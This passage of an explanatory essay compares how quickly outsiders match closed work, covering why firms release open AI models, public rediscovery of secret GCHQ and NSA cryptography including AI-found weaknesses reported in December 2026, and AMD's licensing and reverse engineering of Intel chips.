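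Google gave away Android, its phone operating system, to protect its search advertising, according to a memo by the investor Kevin Gee (Gee, 2026, *The Structural Case for Open-Source AI*). Google earns most of its money from advertising, much of it next to search results, so it wants as many people as possible to search. After 2007 the iPhone put Apple between Google and people searching on their phones. Google had to pay Apple to remain the default search engine, and Apple could raise the price. Google responded by letting any phone maker install Android for free, and in effect paid phone makers and network operators to use it by sharing advertising revenue with them. Gee relies on essays by another investor, Bill Gurley, rather than on Google's internal documents, but his account explains why a company would pay others to take its software.

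### A free product against a paid one

Many supporters of open source expected Linux to beat Windows because its users could report and fix faults themselves, so it would improve faster as more people used it. *Dynamic Mixed Duopoly* (Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat, 2006) models this argument mathematically and finds that Windows would usually stay ahead anyway.

In their model, one new group of customers arrives in each period, and each customer takes either Windows at price p or Linux for free. Customers range from x = 0, who values an operating system most, to x = 1, who doesn't value one at all. Windows is worth W(1 − x) to a customer and Linux is worth V(1 − x). A customer buys Windows if the extra value exceeds the price:

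(W − V)(1 − x) > p

The share of new customers who buy Windows is therefore

q = 1 − p/(W − V)

Suppose W is 100 and V is 60. Microsoft makes the most money now by charging 20, which wins half the customers and earns 10 per potential customer. Charging 10 would win three quarters of them but earn only 7.5.

The lower price can still be the better choice because each system improves as its user base grows, partly through users' fault reports and partly through the additional programs that other companies write for it. The model assumes that one additional Linux user counts for s times as much as one additional Windows user, where s is greater than 1. If s is 2, Linux gains more from an even split of new customers, with 2 × 0.5 = 1 against 0.5 for Windows. If Windows wins three quarters of them, it gains more, with 0.75 against 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 for Linux.

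Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat show that Windows stays ahead even as s, the amount Linux gains from each user, grows without limit. Microsoft can cut its price until Linux has too few users to catch up. If each Linux user counted nine times as much, Microsoft would need about 90% of new customers to hold its position, and in this example it could get them by charging 4.

This result assumes that Windows starts ahead, that customers consider only what is best for them now, and that Microsoft is willing to give up profit today for a stronger position later. If Microsoft maximised only its current profit, Linux would replace Windows. Linux also wins if the benefit of past users fades so quickly that even giving Windows away could not preserve its lead. Fixed development costs, which the basic model leaves out, would make Microsoft more likely to be forced out of the market.

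The paper tests one implication with data from 45 countries. Pirated Windows is free, like Linux, so piracy should reduce Linux use. Countries with more software piracy did have fewer Linux servers relative to Windows ones, but the evidence is weak. The p-value is 0.09, meaning that if piracy and Linux use were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would turn up about 9% of the time.

The prediction held up well for desktop computers, where Windows stayed dominant, but badly for servers. One likely reason is that the model assumes Linux improves only through its users, and leaves out companies like IBM that paid to improve it because they wanted to sell servers. Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat argue that a company can plan ahead while a loose group of contributors cannot, but by 2006 many of those contributors worked for companies that had their own plans.

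### Who gives away AI models

Sharing development costs explains much of why companies pay for Linux, but little of why they pay for open AI models. Contributors cannot merge their changes into one set of weights, so ten companies that each release a model have usually paid for ten training runs. They can share methods, and Gee argues that this is an advantage because laboratories with different constraints try different ideas and can build on what the others publish. That may speed up progress, but it does not spread the cost of a large training run among them.

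The complement motive carries over more easily. Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models, so it benefits when good models are cheap and people use more of them. According to Gee, it has committed $26 billion to developing open-weight models. Amazon's cloud business rents out computers and already charges customers for running free databases, so it can also profit when they run open models. But its interests are mixed. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, notes that Amazon has also invested in Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell closed models.

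A company that has built a very good model can also sell access to it. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) analyzes this choice. In the paper, a technology company owns some of the software products that could use its AI model, and outsiders own the rest. In each period, the company can release the model permanently or keep it closed for another period. If it releases the model, everyone uses it and helps to improve it, and the company profits through its own products. If it keeps the model closed, it can charge outsiders for access but must make all the improvements itself. Outsiders who find the price too high use and improve the best existing open model instead.

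The company can charge only for the difference between its model and the free one. Suppose the free model has a quality of 90. If the company's own model has a quality of 92, it would earn very little in fees, so the outside improvements from releasing it are probably worth more. If its quality is 120, the fees would be large. Habibi proves that if there is a quality level at which the two choices are equally profitable, the company will release any model below it and keep any model above it closed. A company that keeps its model closed still charges less than would maximise its current profit, because every customer it loses helps to improve the free rival. Microsoft cuts its price for the same reason in the Windows model.

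The appeal of openness also depends on the company's size. A company with few products of its own gains little from a better model, so it prefers to collect fees. A company with a moderate share of the market gains a lot from outside improvements. One with a very large share can make most of the improvements itself, so openness is less attractive to it.

Habibi also compared 86 real models using their scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. For every 10 points by which a model beat the best open one, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to release it openly. Models from Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 percentage points more likely to be open than similar models from other for-profit developers. This supports the theory but does not establish cause and effect, since a company that intends to sell access may spend more on quality.

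### Meta's changes of course

Meta, which makes most of its money from advertising on Facebook and Instagram, was the most prominent company to release large open models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) gives the early dates. Meta announced Llama on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights only to approved applicants. Somebody leaked them a week later, and Meta at first tried to have the copies removed. In July it released Llama 2 for anyone to download.

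Releasing Llama openly made economic sense for Meta. Zuckerberg pointed out in 2024 that Meta, unlike the closed laboratories, did not depend on selling access to models. It also stood to gain from outside work. Habibi estimates that after the first Llama release, language model researchers increased their activity on the code-sharing site GitHub by 40% to 140% compared with other programmers, though general excitement about AI in early 2023 may explain some of the increase.

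In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", citing safety (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). Meta then mixed open and closed releases, and kept its new flagship, Muse Spark, closed. It changed direction again on 10 August 2026, when it released Muse Glimmer, a family of open-weight models small enough to run on a laptop, and said it planned to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced public model. Meta had made Muse Glimmer by distillation, which here means training it on Muse Spark's outputs.

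Zuckerberg's stated reasons were that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that America needed an answer to Chinese open models. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggests another reason, that Meta wanted to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. That fits Habibi's theory, because a company that cannot charge much for its model loses little by giving it away. Meta's earlier turn towards closed models fits less well, since it was not clearly ahead of anyone. However, the theory is about a company's lead over the best free model, and Meta may have expected a larger lead than it got.

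### The Chinese laboratories

DeepSeek and Moonshot are harder to explain. They have few other products to sell, so on Habibi's theory they should prefer to charge for access. They do charge, but they also publish the weights, which lets other companies run the same model and compete with them. In January 2025, DeepSeek priced its R1 model at $2.19 per million tokens of output (tokens are words or parts of words), compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. In July 2026, Moonshot charged $15 for Kimi K3, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but well above the price of many other models.

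Chinese open-weight laboratories release their models partly because they need to show that they are keeping up with the frontier, according to Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026). Investors and users might otherwise lose interest, and a free model near the frontier is very good publicity. Some demand for a paid service also remains after the weights are published, because few customers own enough hardware to run a model as large as K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Taboga, Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after K3's launch because it could not serve everyone who wanted to use the model.

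Investors seem to have distinguished between companies that mainly sell models and those with other things to sell. From 15 to 17 July 2026, around K3's release, shares in Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) fell by 35.1% and those in MiniMax by 17.1%. Both are Chinese laboratories that mainly sell models. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but have other large businesses, fell by only 0.7% and 1.3%. Taboga warns that other news affected prices on those days, so these figures do not measure the effect of K3 alone.

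Owning a complement gives a company a reason to release good models, but not necessarily its best. Alibaba, which has a cloud business to promote, has published many strong open models under the name Qwen. But in mid-November 2026 it launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, without releasing the weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Alibaba said the model rivalled those of OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, Habibi's theory would predict the decision to withhold the weights, because an open model brings business to every cloud company, while customers who want a closed one have to go to its owner. Google, too, has long kept its largest models closed and released smaller ones.

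### If the money stops

Open models depend on companies that could stop funding them. Linux does too, but if Intel stopped contributing, programmers at more than 200 other organisations could carry on from the same code. If a company stops releasing models, people can keep using the ones they have downloaded, but outsiders usually lack the data and computing power to build the next generation. If every funder stopped while closed laboratories kept improving their models, open models would fall another year behind each year.

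Linux's licence, the GPL, also prevented IBM from improving the kernel and then selling the better version as a closed product, but an AI company trains each new model itself and can decide each time whether to release it openly. If it catches up with the frontier, it has more to gain from keeping the next model closed.

So far, other companies have filled the gaps. While Meta hesitated, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai released strong models. Google and OpenAI, which mainly sell closed models, have published open ones too, and Taboga describes such releases as partly a response to DeepSeek. In Habibi's theory, this might continue because there is always some company behind the leader, and it gives up less by releasing its model. But this is a better reason to expect open models to follow closely than to take the lead. The number of these companies may also shrink, because in the same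 theory, as free models improve and development gets more expensive, only larger companies still find it worthwhile to train a new one.

The replacements have also come during an investment boom. DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, raised its first outside capital only in mid-2026, according to Gee. Interconnects expected Chinese open-weight laboratories to have funding trouble before other developers did, possibly by the end of 2026, and their models to show the effects three to nine months later. If investors lost confidence in the whole group, several laboratories could cut back at once. Interconnects also expected new sources of money to appear, because governments and companies will not want to depend on a few American firms. Training a model near the frontier costs little compared with running one for very many users, so a government that wanted an open model could probably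 afford one.

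## Independent rediscovery: secret and public cryptography

Open AI models exist because companies choose to publish them. In cryptography, by contrast, outsiders caught up with governments without seeing their secret work, and in the most famous case without knowing it existed.

An intelligence agency and a university that want to send messages safely have the same problem and can use the same mathematics to solve it, much of it centuries old. If a method exists, either of them can find it. Outside researchers have one advantage over the agency. They publish their work to each other, so a researcher anywhere can take up a problem where another got stuck.

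### Public-key encryption at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key, a secret number that controls how a cipher scrambles the text. Somebody had to deliver that key safely, and every pair needed a different one, so a network of 1,000 people needed 499,500 keys. James Ellis, who worked in the branch of Britain's GCHQ that protected government communications, wanted to spare the armed forces this trouble.

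Everyone, including Ellis, thought that secure communication without a shared secret key was impossible, because an eavesdropper who knows everything the recipient knows can read everything the recipient can. Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that he changed his mind after reading a 1944 Bell Telephone report. The report proposed that the person receiving a phone call add noise to the line and then subtract it, so that an eavesdropper would hear only the noise. The recipient needs no key from the sender because the recipient takes part in the encryption.

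In January 1970 Ellis proved in *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption* that the same trick could work for digital messages. His proof uses three enormous imaginary tables that anyone may own, including the eavesdropper. The recipient picks a random number k, looks it up in the first table and sends the result, x. The sender looks up x and the message p in the second table and sends back the result, z. The recipient then looks up z and k in the third table to recover p. The entries of the first two tables are in random order, so working backwards from x to k, or from x and z to p, means searching through about 10³⁰ entries if the numbers are 100 bits long. Nobody could build such tables, and Ellis stressed that this was only an existence proof. Attempts to find a practical version had failed, though some had come "tantalisingly near to success".

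The practical version took almost four more years. *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) described it in little more than a page. The scheme uses remainders, and "a mod n" means the remainder when a is divided by n. Here is the scheme with very small numbers.

The recipient picks two prime numbers, p = 5 and q = 7, and sends the sender their product, n = 35. (Neither prime may divide the other minus one.) To encrypt a message M, the sender raises it to the power n and keeps the remainder:

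C = Mⁿ mod n

If the message is 2, then 2³⁵ is 34,359,738,368, which leaves a remainder of 18 on division by 35. The sender transmits 18.

Cocks had the recipient decrypt in two small steps. The first needs a number that gives a remainder of 1 when multiplied by p and divided by q − 1. Since 5 × 5 = 25 and 25 mod 6 = 1, that number is 5. The second needs the same thing with p and q exchanged, and since 7 × 3 = 21 and 21 mod 4 = 1, that number is 3. The recipient then calculates

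18⁵ mod 7 = 2 and 18³ mod 5 = 2

The only number from 0 to 34 that leaves 2 on division by both 7 and 5 is 2, which was the message.

Ellis points out that one step would also do. The recipient finds a number d for which nd leaves 1 on division by (p − 1)(q − 1), which is 24 here. That number is 11, because 35 × 11 = 385 = 16 × 24 + 1, and

18¹¹ mod 35 = 2

This works because of a theorem Pierre de Fermat stated in 1640. If q is prime, raising a number to a power that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by q − 1 does not change the number's remainder mod q. Encrypting and then decrypting raises the message to the power 385, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 or by 6, so decryption recovers the original message.

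An eavesdropper sees 35 and 18 but needs 24 to find d, and getting 24 requires factoring 35 into its two primes. That is easy for 35, but nobody has published a practical way to do it on an ordinary computer when the primes have hundreds of digits each.

Two months later Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found a different method. It resembles sending a box back and forth with two padlocks. The sender locks the box, the recipient adds a second lock, the sender removes the first, and the recipient removes the second. *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974) uses secret powers as the locks, which can be applied and undone in any order. Each message took three transmissions.

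Williamson later simplified it. Both sides know a base and a prime, for instance 2 and 11. One side secretly picks 3 and sends 2³ mod 11 = 8. The other secretly picks 4 and sends 2⁴ mod 11 = 5. Each then raises the number it received to its own secret power. The first gets 5³ mod 11 = 4 and the second gets 8⁴ mod 11 = 4. They can use this shared 4 as a key, although neither sent it. To find it, an eavesdropper would have to work out one of the secret powers or find a shortcut, which is very hard when the numbers are large.

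According to their own papers, Ellis had the idea in 1970 but no usable system, Cocks had the first usable system in 1973, and Williamson did not write down the shared-key method until 10 August 1976. Secondary accounts often blur who did what. For example, *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, a tribute from the US National Security Agency (NSA), dates all three men's work to 1973.

One reason for the delay was that nobody could prove the methods were secure, which led Williamson (1976), in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, to "doubt the whole theory". Williamson estimated that a minicomputer would need about five minutes for one exchange and thought that special hardware could make it practical. GCHQ's mathematicians also needed outside research on how many steps a calculation must take, but Williamson regretted lacking the background to follow relevant work in the open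 literature.

### The same discoveries in public

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, suggested public-key encryption at a conference in June 1976. That November, three months after Williamson's note, their paper *New Directions in Cryptography* described the shared-key method. The paper also set out what a full encryption system like Cocks's would have to do, but they did not yet have one. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) read the paper, found such a system and wrote it up in April 1977. People now call it RSA, after their initials.

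RSA generalises Cocks's scheme. The sender raises the message to a power e that the recipient has chosen, instead of to the power n:

C = Mᵉ mod n, M = Cᵈ mod n, where de mod (p − 1)(q − 1) = 1

Cocks's version is the special case e = n. With n = 35 and e = 5, the message 2 becomes 2⁵ mod 35 = 32. Here d is also 5, and 32⁵ mod 35 = 2. (With such small primes e and d can coincide, but with large ones they normally differ.)

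Ellis calls the differences superficial, and mathematically they are, but a free choice of e saves a lot of computation. If n has 2,048 bits, raising a message to the power n takes about 3,000 multiplications, while the popular choice e = 65,537 takes 17. RSA also provides digital signatures, which Diffie and Hellman had proposed. The owner of the secret d applies it to a document, and anyone can then use e to confirm that the owner signed it. Cocks's note does not mention this use, and Ellis's history describes no GCHQ equivalent. GCHQ was trying to deliver military messages, while academics were also thinking about contracts and payments between strangers, for which signatures matter at least as much as secrecy.

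GCHQ said nothing for another twenty years. It released Ellis's history in December 1997, days after he died, according to *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998). The cryptographer Matt Blaze sent other researchers a link to the history, calling it the most interesting paper he had seen in a while (*secret history of the development of PK crypto*, Blaze, 1997). The 1970 report itself stayed classified until 2016, according to a mailing-list post, *Director GCHQ speaks at MIT*.

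Luck is a poor explanation for these discoveries, because a third person reached the same idea independently. In 1974 Ralph Merkle, then a student at the University of California, Berkeley, who knew of neither group, worked out a way for strangers to agree on a key in public. His method was much less efficient than theirs, and a journal published it only in 1978. A better explanation is that computers had started to communicate over networks, and the old way of delivering keys was becoming a problem for everyone.

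GCHQ took 46 months to get from Ellis's proof to Cocks's system, while the academics took 10 months to get from Diffie and Hellman's first suggestion to RSA. Cocks had only just joined GCHQ and reportedly solved the problem within a day of hearing about it. The delay came from the time it took for someone who knew the right number theory to come across the problem, and Ellis admits he was weak in that subject. Publication put the same problem in front of every number theorist who read the journal.

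Publishing the method also improved estimates of how secure it was. Cocks assumed that factoring the public number n would take about n^(1/4) steps, or around 10³² for a 129-digit number. The inventors of RSA published a number of that length as a challenge in 1977. In 1994, some 600 volunteers factored it over the internet with a newer algorithm, using roughly 10¹⁷ computer instructions.

### Rediscovering how to break ciphers

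Public-key encryption was a new way to protect messages. Agencies also kept methods for breaking ciphers secret, and one of those methods stayed secret much longer than public-key encryption did.

In the early 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. DES scrambles 64 bits at a time in 16 rounds. Each round uses eight small tables called S-boxes, which replace one group of bits with another. IBM and the NSA published the S-boxes but not the reasons for choosing them, and many academics suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the tables.

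In 1990, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, published a powerful new attack they called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the target to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in the same chosen bits, and follows that difference through the rounds. A perfect cipher would turn the chosen difference into every possible difference equally often, but real S-boxes produce some more often than others, and this bias gradually reveals the key. Against DES, the best pattern holds through two rounds about once in 234 tries. It has to hold through six of these two-round steps, so it works about once in 234⁶, or 2⁴⁷, attempts. An attacker would therefore need the target to encrypt over a petabyte of chosen text, which made the attack impractical.

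Other ciphers of the period did far worse than DES. When Biham and Shamir made even slight changes to the S-boxes of DES, the cipher usually became easier to break. Its designers had apparently chosen the S-boxes to withstand an attack that nobody had published. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, confirmed this in the *IBM Journal of Research and Development* in 1994. The IBM team had known the attack by 1974. After talking to the NSA, the team kept its design rules secret because publishing them would have revealed the attack and taken away an advantage the United States had over other countries. The journalist Steven Levy later reported that the NSA had known the attack before IBM did, so the public may have been more than 16 years behind.

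By then outsiders had probably found an attack that the designers had missed. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric published linear cryptanalysis, which needs fewer messages and does not require the attacker to choose them. The next year Matsui used it to recover a DES key in fifty days with twelve workstations. The S-boxes give no special protection against this attack, which suggests that neither IBM nor the NSA knew of it in the 1970s, although the NSA may have found it later.

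In the next case, outside researchers knew there was a flaw to look for. In 1993 the US standards agency NIST published the Secure Hash Algorithm (SHA), which the NSA had designed. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and it fails if somebody can find two files with the same fingerprint. A year later NIST announced that SHA had a flaw, and in 1995 it issued a repaired version, SHA-1, without explaining what the flaw was.

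The two public versions differed by a single operation. SHA stretches each block of input from 16 words of 32 bits into 80 words by combining earlier words. In the original, each bit of a new word depended only on bits in the same position in earlier words, so an attacker could treat that part of the function as 32 small copies of the same problem. The repaired version, SHA-1, rotates every new word by one place, which mixes the positions. In August 1998 the French researchers Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux published an attack that used this weakness to find two files with the same fingerprint in about 2⁶¹ steps instead of the expected 2⁸⁰, around half a million times faster. The attack did not work on SHA-1.

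The NSA designed the Skipjack cipher in secret during the 1980s and later put it in the Clipper chip, a government device for encrypting phone calls. It declassified the design in June 1998. Biham, Shamir and Alex Biryukov then found an attack on 31 of the cipher's 32 rounds that was slightly faster than trying every key. Nobody has published a comparable attack on all 32. The NSA may have known about such attacks and added just enough rounds to stop them, or it may have been lucky. In either case, by 1998 a few academics needed only months to analyse one of the agency's ciphers almost to the point of a full attack.

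### How long the secrets lasted

| Secret | Closed side | Public | Lag | What outsiders had to go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months | Nothing |
| Encryption based on factoring | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 4 months | Nothing from GCHQ |
| Agreeing on a key in public | August 1976 in writing, earlier in thought | November 1976 | 3 months, or up to nearly 3 years | Nothing from GCHQ |
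| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 or earlier | 1990 | At least 16 years | DES, with unexplained S-boxes |
| Flaw in the first SHA | 1994 or earlier | 1998 | At least 4 years | The repair |
| Attack on most of Skipjack | Unknown | 1998 | Unknown | The full cipher, from June 1998 |

Outsiders had no clues to public-key encryption, yet they rediscovered it sooner than the secret behind DES, a cipher that had been in print since 1975. This is probably mostly because more people were looking for it. Public-key encryption would be useful to anyone with a computer network, and it needed number theory, which universities had taught for generations. Codebreaking was barely an academic subject when IBM designed DES, and its main annual conference, CRYPTO, began only in 1981.

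The secret was also hard to discover by studying DES, because the attack barely works on a cipher built to resist it. A researcher who had the right idea in 1980 and tried it on DES might have concluded that it was no good. The attack did work on weaker ciphers of the 1980s, such as the Japanese cipher FEAL. With SHA, Chabaud and Joux knew that there was a flaw and could see which operation removed it. By 1998, many more people could also use such a clue.

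The lags seem to have shortened as the public field grew, but the cases are too few and too different to establish a trend.

### When the public set the standard

By the late 1990s DES had become too weak because its keys were only 56 bits long. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000. NIST had already begun to look for a replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), by the opposite method from the one used for DES. In September 1997 it invited anyone in the world to submit a cipher. Entrants had to publish the full design, explain their choices and agree to let everybody use their cipher for free if it won.

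Fifteen designs qualified, and the entrants had good reason to attack their rivals' designs. At the first conference, in August 1998, a group that included Biham and Shamir broke MAGENTA, Deutsche Telekom's entry, almost as soon as its designers had presented it. A year later NIST narrowed the field to five finalists, including one from IBM and one that Biham had helped to design. In October 2000 it picked Rijndael, designed by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. Rijndael was fast on many kinds of hardware and had survived the attacks. In 2003 the US government approved AES for its own classified information, including top secret information if the longer keys were used.

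Thirty years after advising on a cipher whose design rules the public was not allowed to see, the NSA was protecting classified information with AES, which two academics from another country had designed. The agency may still have known things about AES that it did not publish, but it trusted the cipher enough to use it. In this part of cryptography, the NSA and the public now relied on the same open standard.

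NIST used similar competitions for later standards, including those for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Researchers can take years to find a fatal flaw in a candidate. One candidate, SIKE, had been open to public review for almost five years when two Belgian researchers broke it in 2022 with about an hour's computing on a single processor core.

### Secrets that nobody has disclosed

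The table includes only secrets whose owners eventually admitted having them or left clear evidence of them. Ellis writes that agencies normally admit to a secret only once further secrecy can bring no benefit. The surest way for a secret to lose its value is for outsiders to find it too. GCHQ made its admission twenty years after RSA, and Coppersmith made his four years after Biham and Shamir. A secret that nobody has rediscovered is still useful, so its owner keeps quiet and it doesn't appear in the table. The table therefore can't show how many other secrets the agencies of 1974 kept from the public.

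Secrets that come out by accident are better evidence, because their owners did not choose when to reveal them. In 2012 security companies discovered Flame, spy software that used a forged Microsoft certificate. Its makers had created the forgery by finding two files with the same fingerprint under MD5, an old hash function. The Dutch cryptographer Marc Stevens reconstructed the method and found that it differed from every published one. But Stevens and colleagues had forged a certificate with their own method in 2008, so the unpublished technique did not give Flame's makers an ability that the public lacked. This suggests that the closed side was not far ahead on MD5 by about 2010, though it is weak evidence about other problems.

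Many websites and apps use elliptic-curve cryptography, a form of public-key cryptography that does arithmetic with points on a curve and needs shorter keys than RSA. The NSA supplied the curves for a standard that NIST adopted in 2000. Each curve came with a seed, a number whose hash determines the curve's shape. The NSA did not say where the seeds came from. Their origin came to light in October 2026 and was harmless.

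The hash was supposed to prevent cheating, because nobody can choose a curve and work back to its seed. But if the NSA had known a secret weakness that affects one curve in a million, it could have tried about a million seeds until one produced a weak curve. For years the best explanation of the seeds was an NSA employee's recollection that they came from a joke about giving two colleagues a raise. No one at the agency could find the records. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the seeds were "just timestamps". An unreleased version of Claude traced them to an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had offered a bounty for the answer, reproduced the result. A hidden weakness is now much less plausible, because the numbers show no sign that anyone searched for a special seed.

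Outsiders took 26 years to recover this secret, but the delay does not measure how far ahead the NSA was, because the secret was a forgotten procedure rather than advanced mathematics. The case also shows that outsiders can mistake an agency's silence for a hidden capability, so undisclosed secrets can make agencies look more capable than they are, as well as less.

### The warnings of December 2026

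A few weeks later, AI companies announced that they had secrets too. Two results appeared within days of each other, and much of the early commentary confused them.

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers with results that an internal version of Claude had found about lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. One paper describes a way for a quantum computer to attack the standards, and the other three support their security. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that a panel of cryptographers judged that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even against the weakest settings. A closed model had gone beyond public knowledge, but anyone can now build on its results because Anthropic published them.

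The second result remains secret. On 2 December the NSA told the owners of sensitive government systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately, because AI companies had reported discoveries affecting systems in use. Apple, Google, Microsoft and five other companies backed the advice that night. The next day British officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery but saw "no immediate threat", according to a report quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. The two companies are withholding the methods and the exact dates.

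This is good evidence that closed models were ahead of public knowledge. Two competing companies reported the weaknesses, and two governments took them seriously enough to act or comment. The evidence does not show how far ahead the models were, because no public discovery date exists yet. According to *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026), people who spoke to the New York Times said that Anthropic had known of the weakness since at least October and that OpenAI replicated it in November. If so, the public was at least two months behind by December, and OpenAI was about a month behind Anthropic. However, "replicated" could mean that OpenAI's researchers knew there was something to find, whereas the joint statement says only that the two companies made their findings separately.

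The closed models may not have been ahead of the NSA. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the agency already knew about the attack. In 2015 the NSA stopped approving 256-bit elliptic curves for secret information and required 384-bit ones, yet it accepted RSA keys that experts rate as no stronger than the 256-bit curves. It also told suppliers still using RSA not to spend much on switching to elliptic curves. The NSA gave progress in quantum computing as its reason, but quantum computers threaten RSA as well. Wang's theory fits these facts, but so does general caution about a newer kind of mathematics. Only the NSA's records could settle this. If Wang is right, the AI companies' discovery belongs in the table above, with a lag of at least eleven years.

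The secret may not last long, because the official advice contains a clue, much as the repair of SHA did. The NSA told organisations to look for uses of elliptic curves other than the two larger standard ones, but it accepted RSA as a stopgap. Within hours, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) concluded from this that 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Researchers now have a good idea of where to look for the weakness. Chabaud and Joux found the flaw in SHA about three years after the repaired version came out. Researchers today can use AI models, and Wang thinks Chinese models could find the weakness within a few months.

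## Licensing, copying and open specifications in chip design

A company that wants to match a rival's chip can buy one, open it and study the circuits under a microscope, whereas academics had no such access to GCHQ's secret papers. Some chip makers also got the plans, through a licence or from spies. Almost all the copiers, including AMD, kept their own versions closed, so these cases show how fast chips can be copied, and RISC-V is the section's example of an open specification.

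### Intel's second source

IBM launched its personal computer, the PC, in August 1981 with a version of Intel's 8086 processor. A computer maker that depends on one factory for its chip is vulnerable to a fire there or a price increase by the supplier. According to the Los Angeles Times (1990), IBM and other computer companies therefore wanted more than one source for the 8086. Intel hoped to make the chip a standard, so it looked for a competitor to manufacture it too.

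Intel approached AMD, a Californian chip maker that was then planning to work with another company, Zilog. AMD considered its earlier experience as Intel's second source a bad one, and it wanted a promise that would cover later generations of chips. The two companies signed a ten-year contract in February 1982. The Supreme Court of California's *Advanced Micro Devices, Inc. v. Intel Corp* (1994) describes how it worked. Either company could offer the other a chip it had developed. If the other accepted, it received the technical information and licences it needed to make and sell the chip, and paid a royalty. The developer also earned points towards the right to make one of the other company's chips, under a formula based on size and complexity. Electronic Design's *A Conversation With Judge J. Barton Phelps*, an interview with the arbitrator who later heard the companies' dispute, compares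 the points to frequent flyer miles.

AMD paid Intel cash for the 8086 design and, under a 1984 amendment to their agreement, substantial royalties for the design of its successor, the 286. AMD therefore didn't have to reverse-engineer the chips, and it eventually sold 286s that ran faster than any of Intel's.

In mid-1984 Intel decided to be the only maker of its next processor, the 386. AMD could earn the rights to the 386 only if Intel accepted enough AMD chips in exchange, so Intel stopped accepting them. It kept this decision secret because computer makers might have avoided a chip with a single supplier. A manager wrote in a 1985 note that Intel did not need a second source, "especially since everyone assumes AMD will be one". AMD continued to believe in the agreement for about two years.

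AMD eventually turned to reverse engineering, which means taking a chip apart, working out what each piece does and designing a new layout that does the same. The 386 became available in July 1986, and AMD released its Am386 56 months later, in March 1991. AMD spent only part of that time working on the chip. The arbitrator found that AMD had guessed Intel's intentions by mid-1985 and should have gone to arbitration then, or started on the 386 as soon as it could buy one. He blamed the result on "AMD's inertia" and refused to award the hundreds of millions of dollars in lost profits that AMD wanted.

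AMD copied more directly for the next generation, the 486. According to AMD's *Form 10-Q*, it copied "bit for bit" the 486's microcode, the small built-in program that breaks complicated instructions into simple steps. This meant AMD didn't have to work out for itself how Intel's chip behaved in every odd case. But the companies spent years in court over whether AMD had the right to copy the microcode, and AMD had to prepare a version written from scratch in case it lost.

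| Intel chip | Intel's date | AMD's equivalent | Lag | How AMD got the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8086 | 1978 | 1982 contract | About 4 years | Licence |
| 286 | 1982 | 1984 amendment | About 2 years | Licence |
| 386 | October 1985 (available July 1986) | Am386, March 1991 | 5 years 5 months (4 years 8 months from availability) | Reverse engineering |
| 486 | April 1989 | Am486, April 1993 | 4 years | Reverse engineering and copied microcode |
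| Pentium | March 1993 | K5, March 1996 | 3 years | Its own design |
| Pentium III | February 1999 | Athlon, August 1999 | None (the Athlon was faster) | Its own design |

The dates for the 8086 and 286 are when AMD got the rights, so those lags depend on negotiations, not on how hard the chips were to make. But losing the licence clearly delayed AMD, whose lag was more than three years longer for the 386 than for the 286.

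### Copying the IBM PC without reading it

IBM built the PC mostly from parts that anyone could buy. The main exception was the BIOS, a program of about 8 kilobytes stored permanently in a chip. It started the machine and handled the keyboard, screen and disks for the operating system. IBM printed the whole BIOS in its technical manual, where competitors could read it but not legally copy it. Some copied it anyway, and IBM sued them.

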